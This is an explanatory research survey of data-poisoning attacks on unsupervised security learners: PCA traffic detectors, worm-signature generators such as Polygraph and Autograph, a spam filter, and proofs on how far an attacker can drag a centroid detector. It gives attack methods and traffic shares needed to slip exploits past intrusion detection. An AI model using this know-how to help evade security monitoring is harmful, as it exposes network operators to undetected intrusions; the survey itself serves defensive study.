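# Poisoning anomaly detectors, clustering and other unsupervised learners

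## Learning from unlabelled data and how it can be poisoned

Data poisoning is the deliberate contamination of a program's training data to change what the program learns. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. These classifiers train on examples already labelled with the right answer. Many security systems have no such labels and rely on unsupervised learners, which find structure in unlabelled data. An anomaly detector, for instance, learns a model of normal data and raises an alarm when a new item departs from that model by more than a threshold. A clustering algorithm groups similar items, for example sorting malware samples into families by their behaviour.

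Security engineers learn from unlabelled data mostly because they have to. There are often no labelled anomalies, and any that exist rarely cover everything that could go wrong, according to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020). So engineers collect whatever data comes in, assume that most of it is normal, and treat departures from it as suspicious. Anyone who can add data to that collection can therefore influence what counts as normal.

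### One detector through its cycle

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector of this kind on traffic from Abilene, a backbone network that connected American universities. Their data give the average traffic volume on 54 links for each five-minute interval, so a week is 2,016 rows of 54 numbers.

The detector first uses one week of rows to fit a compact model of how the loads on the links usually rise and fall together. It then scores each new row by how badly it fits the model, and raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold. Traffic habits change, so the model fits worse over time and the operator has to retrain it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe a slow attack on this detector. They assume that the detector retrains at the start of each week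 on the traffic from the previous week (the retraining window), minus every row that it flagged as anomalous.

Dropping the flagged rows protects against crude contamination, but it also makes the new model's training data depend on what the old model flags. If the detector misses an attack row, the row stays in the window and counts as normal next week. Harmless but unfamiliar rows that set off an alarm are dropped, so the new model never learns the change in traffic that made retraining necessary. An attacker can exploit the missed rows by keeping each week's contamination just small enough to escape the current model, then adding a little more the week after. Researchers call this a boiling-frog attack. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) had already warned in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that continuous training could make poisoning easier and that gradual poisoning might be hard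 to notice.

### Two errors and one threshold

A detector's false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that set off an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when there are many harmless items. With 2,016 rows a week, nearly all of them harmless, a rate of 1% means about 20 false alarms a week.

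Ruff and colleagues point out that it is easy to avoid false alarms by drawing a boundary wide enough to take in all the normal data, but hard to keep misses low at the same time. The usual practice is to fix a tolerable false positive rate and then look for the tightest boundary that achieves it. An operator without labels can estimate the false positive rate by assuming that the training data are mostly harmless, but measuring the false negative rate requires known attacks.

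Setting the threshold from the training data gives the attacker a second way to evade detection. Suppose an operator who wants a 1% false positive rate trains a model on 1,000 harmless rows and sets the threshold just below the ten highest scores. If an attacker had added 20 rows to that data, all scoring higher than any harmless row, the top 1% of the 1,020 rows would still be about ten rows, all of them the attacker's. The threshold would then be above the scores of every harmless row and about half of the attacker's rows, so an attack resembling that half would pass. This happens even if the added rows don't change the model of normal traffic, though they usually do.

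### The learners

The simplest detector computes the average μ of the training items and flags any item x farther than a radius R from it (‖x − μ‖ > R). A common refinement, the Mahalanobis distance, scales each direction by how much the data vary in it, so a small departure counts for more in directions where the data hardly vary. The average is vulnerable to poisoning because adding an item x to n others shifts it by (x − μ)/(n + 1), which grows without limit as x moves farther away.

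Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most. If the loads on two links rise and fall together, their measurements plotted against each other lie along a diagonal, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation in what is left over. Huang, Al-Azzawi and Brani (2014), in *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection*, report that three or four components capture most of the variation in link traffic in three network settings. A PCA detector keeps those few directions as its normal subspace and splits each new row x into a part inside the subspace and a remainder. The remainder is (I − VVᵀ)x, where the columns of V are the retained directions, and the detector raises an alarm when its squared length exceeds the threshold. A surge on only one of the two links falls off the diagonal and leaves a large remainder.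 Because PCA chooses directions by variance, an attacker who adds erratic extra traffic, or chaff, along one route can turn the subspace towards that route.

k-means is a clustering algorithm. The user picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Each round lowers, or at least doesn't raise, the sum of squared distances between the items and their centres. The result can also serve as an anomaly detector, with the distance to the nearest centre as the score. The centres are averages, though, and a distant item drags them just as it drags μ.

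Hierarchical clustering, which uses no centres, starts with each item as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the closest pair is farther apart than a cutoff. The linkage rule defines the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members, and complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members. For example, if one cluster has items at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and another has items at 6, 7 and 8, they are 4 apart by single linkage and 8 apart by complete linkage. A cutoff of 3 keeps them separate under either rule, but adding one item at 4, called a bridge point, would join them under single linkage.

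An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer too narrow to carry all the information. Training therefore favours patterns that the data share, and the network reproduces items that fit those patterns more accurately than items that don't. The anomaly score is the reproduction error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the network's output. With purely linear layers and this error measure, the best such network finds the same subspace as PCA; the usual nonlinear layers let it fit curved shapes. If the training set contains enough unwanted items, the network learns to reproduce those too. *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) argues more generally that such detectors need clean training data, which is hard to get in practice.

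One-class detectors learn a boundary around the data without modelling the data itself. One of them, support vector data description, fits a ball with centre c and radius R by minimising R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, where n is the number of training items and ξᵢ measures how far item i lies outside the ball. The first term shrinks the ball, and the second adds a penalty for every item left outside. The user sets the size of the penalty through ν, a number between 0 and 1. A small ν makes the penalty large, so the ball expands to include stray items, including any that an attacker has planted. A related method, the one-class support vector machine, separates most of the data from the origin with a flat surface called a hyperplane, as *Multi-Perspective Anomaly Detection* (2021) explains.

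### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Training data are seldom clean, even when nobody is attacking. Ruff and colleagues describe accidental contamination as a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal items, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the share of the data drawn from P⁻. Some well-known detectors rely on the implicit assumption that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole range of possible values. That may be reasonable for broken sensors, but a poisoner chooses P⁻ and can place every anomaly where it does the most damage. A detector that tolerates 5% random contamination may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses that 5%.

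Attackers want to cause different kinds of damage. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples: a virus author wants the virus to get through, and an unscrupulous merchant wants the defender's system to block a competitor's customers as intruders. Either might target one particular item or a broad class of items.

Huang and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, much as cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the cipher. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge of the data vary more. In their traffic study, an uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic, a locally informed one sees the volume on the link where the chaff enters, and a globally informed one knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could be globally informed, but they tested this case to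 find the limits of the attack. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* similarly assumes that the attacker has the training data, acknowledges that this is generally unrealistic, and suggests that a real attacker could use a substitute sample from the same source.

In some settings the attacker can add whole items to the training data. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, gives the example of people submitting their own files to the platforms that supply training data for malware classifiers. In other settings the attacker can alter many existing items, each by a limited amount. With backbone traffic, the attacker can do this only weakly, because each row sums the traffic of all users and the attacker contributes only part of the total. Huang and colleagues assumed that their attacker could add traffic up to the capacity of the links but could not delay or discard other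 users' traffic or falsify the measurements.

These differences affect what the percentages in the literature mean. When attackers add items, researchers report the share of the training set that those items make up; Cinà and colleagues call a share of up to 10% small and up to 30% medium. If attackers alter measurements instead, the natural figure is the size of the alteration, such as the average increase in traffic on the affected links. An attacker who adds 10% to the traffic may have altered every row in the window, so that figure is not comparable to a 10% share of malware samples.

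Missing labels help the attacker because no user has to be persuaded to mislabel data. An outsider who wants to poison a spam filter does need that, and Huang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect users to label spam as legitimate mail. Nobody labels backbone traffic, so they thought attacks meant to cause either missed detections or false alarms were potentially feasible there.

### Two meanings of "availability"

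Security researchers commonly sort these attacks into integrity and availability attacks, but the meaning of the second term has shifted. In the 2006 taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, an integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. In their 2010 version, integrity attacks work through false negatives, and availability attacks usually work through false positives, because a filter that blocks harmless items denies service to the people who sent them. Whether an attack is targeted or indiscriminate is a separate question in both versions.

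Later surveys tend to merge that question with the first one. Cinà and colleagues treat "indiscriminate" and "availability" poisoning as one category, covering attacks that raise a model's errors in general, and they pair targeted poisoning with integrity. NIST likewise describes availability poisoning as typically an indiscriminate degradation on all samples. But it also lists under availability an attack on detectors in industrial plants that is meant to leave real attacks undetected, which the older taxonomy would call an integrity attack. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) uses the term more narrowly still, describing existing "availability attacks" as those that assume the attacker can perturb every training sample.

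The researchers who devised the chaff attack on PCA still use the older sense. They measured the attack's success by the false negative rate, and in 2008 Rubinstein and colleagues left raising false positives to future work. Huang and colleagues class it as an integrity attack, and Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) titled their book chapter on it *Integrity Attack Case Study*. Because usage varies, the error rate a study measured is a better guide than the attack's name. Neither sense fits clustering well, since an algorithm that only sorts items raises no alarms. The natural measure for clustering is how far the groups differ from those the algorithm would have formed without the added items.

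### Kinds of evidence

A proof covers every attacker its assumptions allow, including ones nobody has thought of, but mathematicians can usually produce one only for simple learners and simple retraining rules. Experiments on recorded traffic test a complete detector on real, irregular data, but each shows only that one attack worked on one network. Their results are hard to compare because, as Huang, Al-Azzawi and Brani observe of traffic studies, researchers use different data sets and look for different anomalies. In simulated attacks, researchers can place poison wherever their calculations suggest, even if no actual file or packet corresponds to that point. Attacks built from working malware or real network queries avoid this problem, at least for the system tested. Industrial test data also reflect the physical limits of pumps and sensors, but the researchers usually staged the attacks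 themselves. Only reports from deployed systems can establish whether anyone poisons such systems outside a laboratory, and outsiders can rarely check those reports because the operator keeps the training data. Evidence that a defence works is also mostly experimental. NIST says that engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice, without a proof of security, and that new attack techniques may yet defeat them.

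## Why security systems that learn without labels were attacked early

Researchers were poisoning learners in network security by 2006, two years before the chaff attack on PCA. The reasons to expect such attacks in this field don't depend on any one algorithm.

### How a stranger's traffic becomes training data

A network anomaly detector trains on the traffic it receives, so anyone who can send traffic can add to its training data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) describes this in terms of file permissions. The attacker has no "write" permission and can't change data the system has already stored, but does have "append" permission, because the system takes in new data as they arrive. A public web server can hardly withdraw that permission, because its purpose is to accept requests from strangers.

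Nobody checks the training data item by item, because anyone who could label every request as harmful or harmless could train on those labels instead. Often the only check is the current model, and a boiling-frog attack can get past that.

These detectors have to keep retraining because normal behaviour drifts. Kloft and Laskov note that traffic varies with the time of day, and that a computer's system calls depend on which programs are running. Some detectors therefore update after every item, and an attacker who fails once can try again. A detector that never forgot old data would be much harder to move (for a simple average, the number of poison items needed grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move it), but it would adapt badly to legitimate change. Slow poisoning can also pass for harmless drift, and Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in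 Adversarial Environments*, notes that many common algorithms assume their data come from a source that stays fixed or, at worst, drifts slowly and harmlessly.

Attacks are also rare, so the regions of the data where they would fall are nearly empty. Suppose a detector retrains on everything it sees and accepts a request if at least five of its 10,000 training requests closely resemble it. An attacker can get a future attack accepted by planting five similar requests, about 0.05% of the data. Rarity doesn't make every learner this easy to poison. If a detector measures distance from one overall average, five extra requests would barely change it unless they were extremely far away.

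Finally, the attacker benefits directly from poisoning the detector, because the intrusion then goes undetected. Kloft and Laskov also mention a cruder benefit: enough false alarms may lead the operator to switch the system off.

Spam filters also retrain on data from strangers, and spammers have money at stake. But someone looks at the mail and labels it, whereas an unsupervised detector has no labels to counter the effect of a few items planted in a region with no other data.

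### Programs that wrote their own worm filters

The first experiments to test this reasoning concerned worms, programs that copy themselves between computers by exploiting a software flaw. Worms spread faster than analysts could write filters against them, so researchers built programs to write the filters automatically. Such a program first collects suspicious flows, where a flow is the data sent over one connection. Some programs use honeypots, decoy computers that honest users have no reason to contact, and treat everything sent to them as suspicious. Others collect the traffic of any sender that seems to be scanning the network for targets. The program then looks for byte strings that are common in the suspicious flows and rare in ordinary ones. Those strings become the worm's signature, and a firewall drops any flow that matches it.

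These generators are only partly unsupervised, because they train on separate pools of suspicious and innocuous traffic, which amount to labels. But software assigns the labels without human review, and outsiders supply the data. To get traffic into the suspicious pool, an attacker has to make it look suspicious, which is easier than making it look normal.

Newsome, Karp and Song published one such generator, Polygraph, in 2005. They designed it for worms that scramble their own bytes with each copy. Such a worm usually has to leave a few bytes fixed for its exploit to work, and Polygraph searched for those. It could produce three types of signature. A conjunction signature lists strings that must all appear, and a subsequence signature requires them in a fixed order. A Bayes signature scores each string higher the more common it is in suspicious traffic relative to innocuous traffic, then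 adds up the scores. The designers expected some harmless flows to end up in the suspicious pool, and reported that Polygraph still worked even if these made up 80% of it.

In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) showed that deliberate noise does more damage than stray traffic. Whenever their simulated worm attacked a host, it also sent that host one or two fake flows. Each fake flow contained no exploit and none of the worm's fixed bytes, but it shared two random five-byte strings with the worm copy it accompanied, which differed for every copy.

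The fakes worked because of how Polygraph separates worms from noise. It clusters the suspicious flows, at each step merging the pair whose shared strings appear least often in innocuous traffic. Two random five-byte strings are rarer in ordinary traffic than the two fixed bytes of the exploit used in this test, so the algorithm tended to merge each worm copy with its own fake instead of with another worm copy. The resulting signature matched that one copy and would miss the next one.

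Attacking Bayes signatures required a different method, which the same fakes could include. Perdisci and colleagues took text such as "Firefox/0.10.1", which appeared in 12.2% of the web requests they sampled, cut it into overlapping nine-character pieces and scattered the pieces through the fakes. Polygraph learned to treat each piece as a mild sign of the worm. A genuine request from that browser contained all the pieces, so its total score could exceed the worm's. In one test, the threshold had to be low enough to block 11.74% of innocuous requests, because any higher threshold missed every copy of the worm.

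Perdisci and colleagues ran 45 trials with one pair of text strings and 20 with another, counting a Bayes signature as useless if it blocked more than 1% of innocuous requests. With one fake per worm flow, half the pool was noise, and all three signature types failed together in 44% of the first set of trials and 20% of the second. With two fakes per worm flow, the figures were 62% and 85%. The paper's claim that 50% noise could defeat Polygraph most of the time is true of most of the signature types taken singly, but in most trials at that level at least one type still worked. Polygraph's code was not public, so the researchers tested a copy they wrote from the published description.

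These shares are far larger than the handful of planted items in the sparse-data argument. But the pool held only five worm flows, so the attacker needed just five or ten fakes.

### Misleading a generator with correctly sorted data

Perdisci's attack depends on the generator misclassifying fakes as worm traffic. In *Thwarting Signature Learning by Training Maliciously*, published the same year, Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out that a better classifier would prevent this, since software that monitors a running server can detect whether a flow exploited it. They then attacked their own system, assuming that every flow in the suspicious pool was a real worm.

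Their worm carried red herrings, strings that it did not need. Newsome and colleagues put 400 of them into the padding of a working exploit for a web server, and each copy of the worm included each string with probability p. After seeing s copies, Polygraph's conjunction signature contains every string that happened to occur in all of them, which is about 400pˢ red herrings. A new copy evades the signature unless it has all of those too, so the expected false negative rate is

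1 − p^(400pˢ).

With p = 0.995, a signature learned from 100 copies contains about 242 red herrings and misses roughly 70% of new copies. Tests with the modified exploit agreed with the formula.

A second version exploits retraining. Every copy of the worm starts with all 400 red herrings, and the worm drops one each time the defenders issue a new signature, so each signature requires a string that the worm no longer carries until the red herrings run out.

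Newsome and colleagues calculated how many computers a worm would infect during the delay if a million were vulnerable and the learner monitored 1,000 internet addresses. Between one hit on a monitored address and the next, a worm that scans at random infects about one in a thousand of the vulnerable computers still uninfected. They assumed that Polygraph would need five samples to stop an ordinary scrambling worm, which would have infected 4,990 computers by then. Red herrings raise the number of samples needed to 400, by which time the worm would have infected about 33% of the vulnerable computers (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰), or 330,000. The random version of the attack, with p = 0.999, reaches 305,000. These counts come from a model of how worms spread that favours the defence by assuming that every new signature reaches every filter instantly.

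Results depended heavily on the signature generator's design. Hamsa, a rival generator, stops adding strings to a signature once it causes few enough false alarms. Hamsa missed 5% of new copies in the case where Polygraph missed 70%. Polygraph's Bayes signatures also resisted red herrings, because their threshold depends on the innocuous pool, where the red herrings don't appear. Newsome and colleagues worked out another attack on those signatures, in which the worm borrows strings that occur together in a small share of ordinary requests. The defender must then either block those requests or miss the worm.

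An attacker can prepare this attack long in advance. Polygraph's designers had suggested building the innocuous pool from old traffic, recorded before anyone knew of the flaw that the worm exploits. Newsome and colleagues observed that a patient attacker could send harmless flows containing chosen strings while that traffic was being recorded, even before having an exploit. They analysed this possibility but did not test it on live traffic. This is the worm-signature attack most similar to poisoning an anomaly detector, because the planted flows become part of the model of normal data.

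### Making a defence block its own users

Red herrings and noise help a worm get through, whereas the allergy attack described in Chung and Mok's *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006) makes the firewall block the defender's own users. The attacker does this by tricking the signature generator into writing a signature for legitimate traffic. In the older usage, this is an availability attack. Their paper and the one on red herrings both appeared in *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection*, the conference proceedings edited by Zamboni and Kruegel (2006).

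Chung and Mok attacked Autograph, a system that marks a sender as a scanner after too many failed connection attempts and puts its later flows into a suspicious pool. Autograph cuts those flows into blocks and turns the most frequent blocks into signatures. Chung and Mok got two machines marked as scanners, then used them to send fragments of an ordinary request for a university web page. In each round, the machines sent 30 random fragments, each over 50 connections.

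Autograph has a blacklist of strings that it must never use as signatures, and Chung and Mok filled it with blocks from the target requests and from requests for related pages. The attack still worked, because Autograph cuts a fragment into different blocks depending on where the fragment starts. At every setting where the fragments were long enough to yield a signature, at least 80% of the rounds for each of three target pages produced one that would block the page. Many of the signatures would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer.

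Chung and Mok ran the test offline, feeding Autograph only recorded traffic from the two machines. On a live network, other suspicious traffic would have competed with the fragments. They argued that 20 machines sending more copies would overcome this, but did not try it.

Attackers can target pages that don't exist yet to get past a defence that compares each new signature with a sample of normal traffic. Many sites put the date or a serial number in their addresses, so an attacker can predict the address of next month's page, and a signature for it matches nothing in today's traffic. Chung and Mok also studied the designs of eight other systems and judged that one, Vigilante, was not vulnerable. Vigilante replays an attack in isolation and works out which properties of the input caused the harm, so its filters don't include strings that play no part in the attack.

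### Were these the first real targets?

The theory of such attacks is older than any of these systems. Barreno and colleagues trace it to Kearns and Li, whose 1993 paper studied malicious errors in labelled examples. They proved that a learner can in general keep its error rate below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, or about 9% for an error rate of 10%. In 2004 and 2005, several designers of worm-signature generators warned in print that attackers might feed their systems misleading traffic, and the original Polygraph paper discussed red herrings. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues presented their taxonomy in March, Perdisci and colleagues presented noise injection in May, and the red-herring and allergy papers followed in September.

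Worm-signature generators were thus among the first security learners that researchers showed how to poison. They can't be called the first real targets, though, because all three demonstrations took place in laboratories. Newsome and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet widely deployed such a system, so criminals had little to attack. Spam filters, by contrast, were in daily use, and spammers were working to defeat them. The 2004 attacks on spam filters that Barreno and colleagues cite were mostly about evasion, meaning messages written to slip past an already trained filter. But Newsome and colleagues explained in 2006 how their attack on Bayes signatures would carry over to spam filters, and Nelson and colleagues published work on poisoning a spam filter in 2008, the same year as the chaff attack on PCA.

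### What labels do and don't prevent

Nelson's spam study also weakens the idea that security learners were vulnerable because they lacked labels. SpamBayes, the filter he attacked, learns from labelled mail how strongly each word indicates spam. His attacker sends spam containing a dictionary's worth of ordinary words. The user correctly labels these messages as spam, so the filter associates everyday words with spam and begins to reject legitimate mail. Adding 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, to 10,000 training messages made the filter unusable.

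Correct labels fail here, as they did against red herrings, because a label establishes only an item's category and the attacker still chooses everything else in it. Labels do make it harder to plant spam in the legitimate pool, and they let the defender measure damage. Nelson's defence, Reject On Negative Impact, discards a training message if learning from it makes the filter classify other mail worse, and it stopped many of his attacks. The test requires mail whose correct category is already known, and the operator of a detector trained on unlabelled traffic has no equivalent labelled examples.

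## Proofs about how far an attacker can drag an average

Without labels, an operator's main safeguard is often to train only on items that the current detector accepts. Nelson began to study how much protection this gives after working on a detector for viruses in outgoing email. He recounts in his dissertation that his team never considered that the training data might contain malicious items. The first stage of that detector was a one-class support vector machine, which is hard to analyse, so in his 2005 master's thesis he studied a simpler detector that flags anything too far from the average. He and Anthony Joseph published the main result in 2006. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) later used the same detector to introduce readers to attacks on training data, because it is simple enough to analyse theoretically.

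### One centre and one radius

The detector flags any item more than a fixed radius r from the centre c, which is the average of its training items. Only items it accepts join the training data and move the centre. If the attacker's exploit lies D radii outside the boundary, the detector will accept it once the centre has moved D radii towards it.

An average on its own has a breakdown point of practically zero, since one distant item can drag it anywhere. The rejection rule prevents this by accepting only items within r of the centre. The attacker's best choice is therefore an item at the boundary, on the line from the centre to the exploit. That item pulls the centre slightly towards the exploit, the boundary moves with it, and the next item can be placed slightly farther out.

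*Biometric Backdoors* (2019) describes the same procedure against systems that recognise people by a biometric trait and keep updating each person's stored template. The attacker starts from a sample of the victim's trait and submits a series of crafted samples, each inside the accepted region, until the system accepts the attacker as the victim.

### If the detector keeps all its data

Suppose the detector starts with n harmless items and never discards anything. The attacker's first item is r away from the centre and becomes one of n + 1 items, so it moves the average by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack items the shift, measured in radii, is

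1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

For large n, the two sides are almost equal. Rearranged, the formula gives a minimum of n(eᴰ − 1) attack items for a shift of D radii. With n = 1,000 and a shift of five radii, the minimum is about 147,000 items.

This is the cost when the detector updates after every item and the attacker supplies all the new data. Nelson also worked out what happens if it retrains only T times during the attack. He showed that dividing the attack items among the retrainings is equivalent to stacking blocks so that they overhang a ledge as far as possible. The best plan multiplies the total amount of data by the same factor each time, and the cost rises to

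n[(1 − D/T)⁻ᵀ − 1].

In the five-radius example, an attacker limited to ten retrainings has to double the data each time and needs 1,023,000 items. An attacker with 52 retrainings needs about 191,000. With five or fewer, the attack is impossible because each retraining moves the centre by less than one radius.

### If the detector discards old data

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, analysed a detector that holds a fixed number of items, n, and discards one whenever it accepts another. Its update is

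c′ = c + (x − x_old)/n,

where x_old is the discarded item. The attacker's progress now depends on which item the detector discards.

Average-out is the easiest rule to analyse because it subtracts a copy of the current centre instead of a real item. An attack item x on the boundary is at distance r from the centre c, so each one moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it. After i items the shift is exactly i/n radii, so a shift of five radii takes 5,000 items when n is 1,000. Under random-out, the detector discards an item chosen at random. The average of all the items it might discard is the centre, so Kloft and Laskov get the same i/n for the expected shift.

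They treat oldest-out, which discards the item that has been in the window longest, as similar to average-out, but the update formula implies that it is worse for the defender. The oldest items lie behind the moving centre, so discarding them also pushes the centre forward. If the original items have their mean at the starting point, n attack items move the centre by (1 + 1/n)ⁿ − 1, or about 1.7 radii, compared with one radius under average-out. Over longer distances, the attack moves the centre about twice as fast.

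The table gives the approximate number of attack items needed when n is 1,000 and the attacker supplies all the new data.

| Shift in radii | Keep everything | Average-out (random-out on average) | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

Keeping all the data hardly helps against close attacks, though it helps a great deal against distant ones. The real exploits that Kloft and Laskov later measured were all close, within 0.18 radii of the boundary.

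Nearest-out discards the point closest to the new one, so an attacker who keeps adding points in the same place only replaces earlier attack points. To make progress, the attacker has to place each new point as far forward as possible from the one it will replace. No formula gives the total shift, so Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack on 100 random points in 2 to 100 dimensions, adding 500 attack points each time. The shift grew in proportion to the number of attack points. In few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that keeps everything. In many dimensions, it was faster than against average-out, because the points are farther apart and each replacement moves the centre more.

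### If harmless traffic pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied every new item, which is rare in practice. Suppose instead that each new item comes from the attacker with probability v and is otherwise harmless, and that the detector uses average-out. An attack item pushes the centre forward by 1/n radii. A harmless item comes, on average, from the original centre, so when the centre has shifted by D it pulls it back by D/n. The average movement per item is therefore

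[v − (1 − v)D]/n.

The push and the pull balance when the centre has shifted by D = v/(1 − v) radii, where v is the attacker's share of the traffic. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can shift the centre by about 0.11 radii, and one with half can shift it by one radius. Shifting it by five radii would take 83% of the traffic.

Kloft and Laskov prove the same limit in their 2012 article and show how quickly the centre approaches it. After i new items of either kind, the expected shift is

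[1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)ⁱ] · v/(1 − v).

With n = 1,000 and v = 10%, the centre covers half the distance after about 770 items, of which about 77 are the attacker's. Increasing the window size n slows the attack but doesn't lower the limit.

They conclude that if an exploit lies beyond the limit, the attack fails even with infinite effort. This holds for the average shift, but in a finite window the centre also moves randomly around its average position. For n = 1,000 and v = 10%, their bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to 0.025 radii, which is not negligible compared with a limit of 0.11. An exploit slightly beyond the limit might therefore succeed by chance if the attacker kept going.

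Kloft and Laskov also assume that the harmless items are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that their average is the original centre, and that all of them lie within one radius of it. They further assume that the detector accepts every harmless item even after the centre has moved, but they drop this assumption later in the article because it hides a weakness. As the centre moves, harmless items on the far side fall outside the boundary and the detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back. If the centre moved more than two radii, the detector would reject all harmless items and the attacker would control everything it learned.

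### Using false alarms as a brake

Those rejected items are false alarms, so a rising false positive rate is a sign that the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov add a rule that returns the detector to a safe earlier state if the false positive rate exceeds a limit α. They also assume that harmless data are symmetrical along the direction of the attack, so that resets don't help the attacker. The expected shift is then at most

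[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)].

With v = 10% and α = 0.5%, this limit is 0.117 radii, barely more than the 0.111 from the simpler theorem. The rule keeps the limit valid by preventing the detector from gradually excluding the harmless data, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has enough traffic to reach the exploit within that limit.

The operator needs to know the false positive rate to apply the rule. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for instance for 24 hours, and estimating the rate before the detector learns from the data. If α is too low, ordinary fluctuations will keep learning switched off almost permanently. An attacker could presumably also keep it off by sending odd but harmless requests, which an operator without labels can't easily tell from real users' requests.

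### Tests with web requests and real exploits

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on ten days of web traffic from a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They drew a random sample of 2,950 requests from a total of 145,069, which averaged 489 bytes each. The attacks were 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a security testing toolkit, edited to look like traffic to the same server. They described each request by how often every possible three-byte sequence occurred in it, and they set the radius to give a false positive rate of 0.1%.

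In the first experiment, the attacker had full control over new data and faced a nearest-out detector with 250 items. All 20 exploits eventually got through. The attacker had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the items, or about 5 to 88 requests. Progress was again linear, at about half the speed the formula predicts for average-out.

They attribute the slower progress to the approximations needed to turn an ideal attack point into a request. Most combinations of three-byte counts don't correspond to any string of bytes, and finding the closest string is computationally hard. They instead joined pieces of ordinary requests in roughly the right proportions. Web servers ignore the body of a GET request, so an attacker could put the result there, but such requests can become conspicuously long.

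They then used the limit v/(1 − v) to calculate the share of traffic an attacker would need for each exploit. The exploits were 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. They checked two of these predictions by simulating attacks on an average-out detector. For the farthest exploit, which targets Microsoft's web server, the predicted share was 15.2%; the attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. For the closest, which targets the administration program ALT-N WebAdmin, the predicted share was 5.5%; the attack succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

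The simulation fits the theory impressively well, but it was designed to meet one of the theory's main assumptions. The harmless requests were random draws from a fixed pool, so the traffic had no daily rhythm or drift. The results therefore confirm the formula only for stable traffic.

Kloft and Laskov argue that needing such shares of the traffic could make an attack impractical on highly visible sites. On a small site, an attacker needs far fewer requests to reach them. The institute's server received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would need to add only about 840 a day for a 5.5% share, or 2,600 a day (fewer than two a minute) for 15.2%.

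Timing can make the attack even easier. The theorem assumes that attack items arrive at random among harmless ones, but an attacker can send them all at once. In a window of 1,000 items, 58 consecutive attack items shift an average-out detector by 0.058 radii, enough for the closest exploit. Sending them during a quiet hour at night would work nearly as well. The shift depends on the attacker's share of the items arriving during the attack, which can be far higher than their daily average share.

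### Adapting to drift and resisting poison

Keeping all the data gives better protection in these calculations, at least against distant attacks, but Nelson regards it as impractical, as do Kloft and Laskov, because the detector would stop adapting. Suppose the institute's detector had kept a year of requests, about 5.3 million, when a redesign of the website moved normal traffic to a new average. Even if the detector accepted all the new requests, its centre would take another year to move halfway to the new average. An average-out detector with a window of 1,000 would get halfway after about 690 requests, in little more than an hour.

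A detector that follows real changes is easy to poison, because a redesign and an attack both produce a run of accepted items on one side of the centre, and the update formula treats them alike. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. With a window ten times larger, an attacker with full control needs ten times as many items, but the detector also takes ten times as long to follow a real change. The boiling-frog attack on PCA also exploits the need to retrain.

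Adding a separate program that detects drift and calls for a human check may not remove this trade-off. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) showed in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that data can change in ways that commonly used drift detectors miss. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied drift detectors paired with malware classifiers in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, and found that attacks on the classifiers work differently against the drift detectors. Testing the classifier alone is therefore a poor guide to the security of the pair.

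A drift alarm is also weak evidence of poisoning. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of connected devices, few detected drifts coincided with poisoning, and there was no clear overlap when the attack flipped labels. Those systems learned from labelled data, so the result applies only indirectly to unsupervised detectors.

### Where the proofs stop

Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed, arguing that operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms. They acknowledge that an attacker could also target the radius if the detector learned it. If the operator sets the radius from the training data, the attacker's items can enlarge it while moving the centre, so the exploit could get through sooner than the formulas predict.

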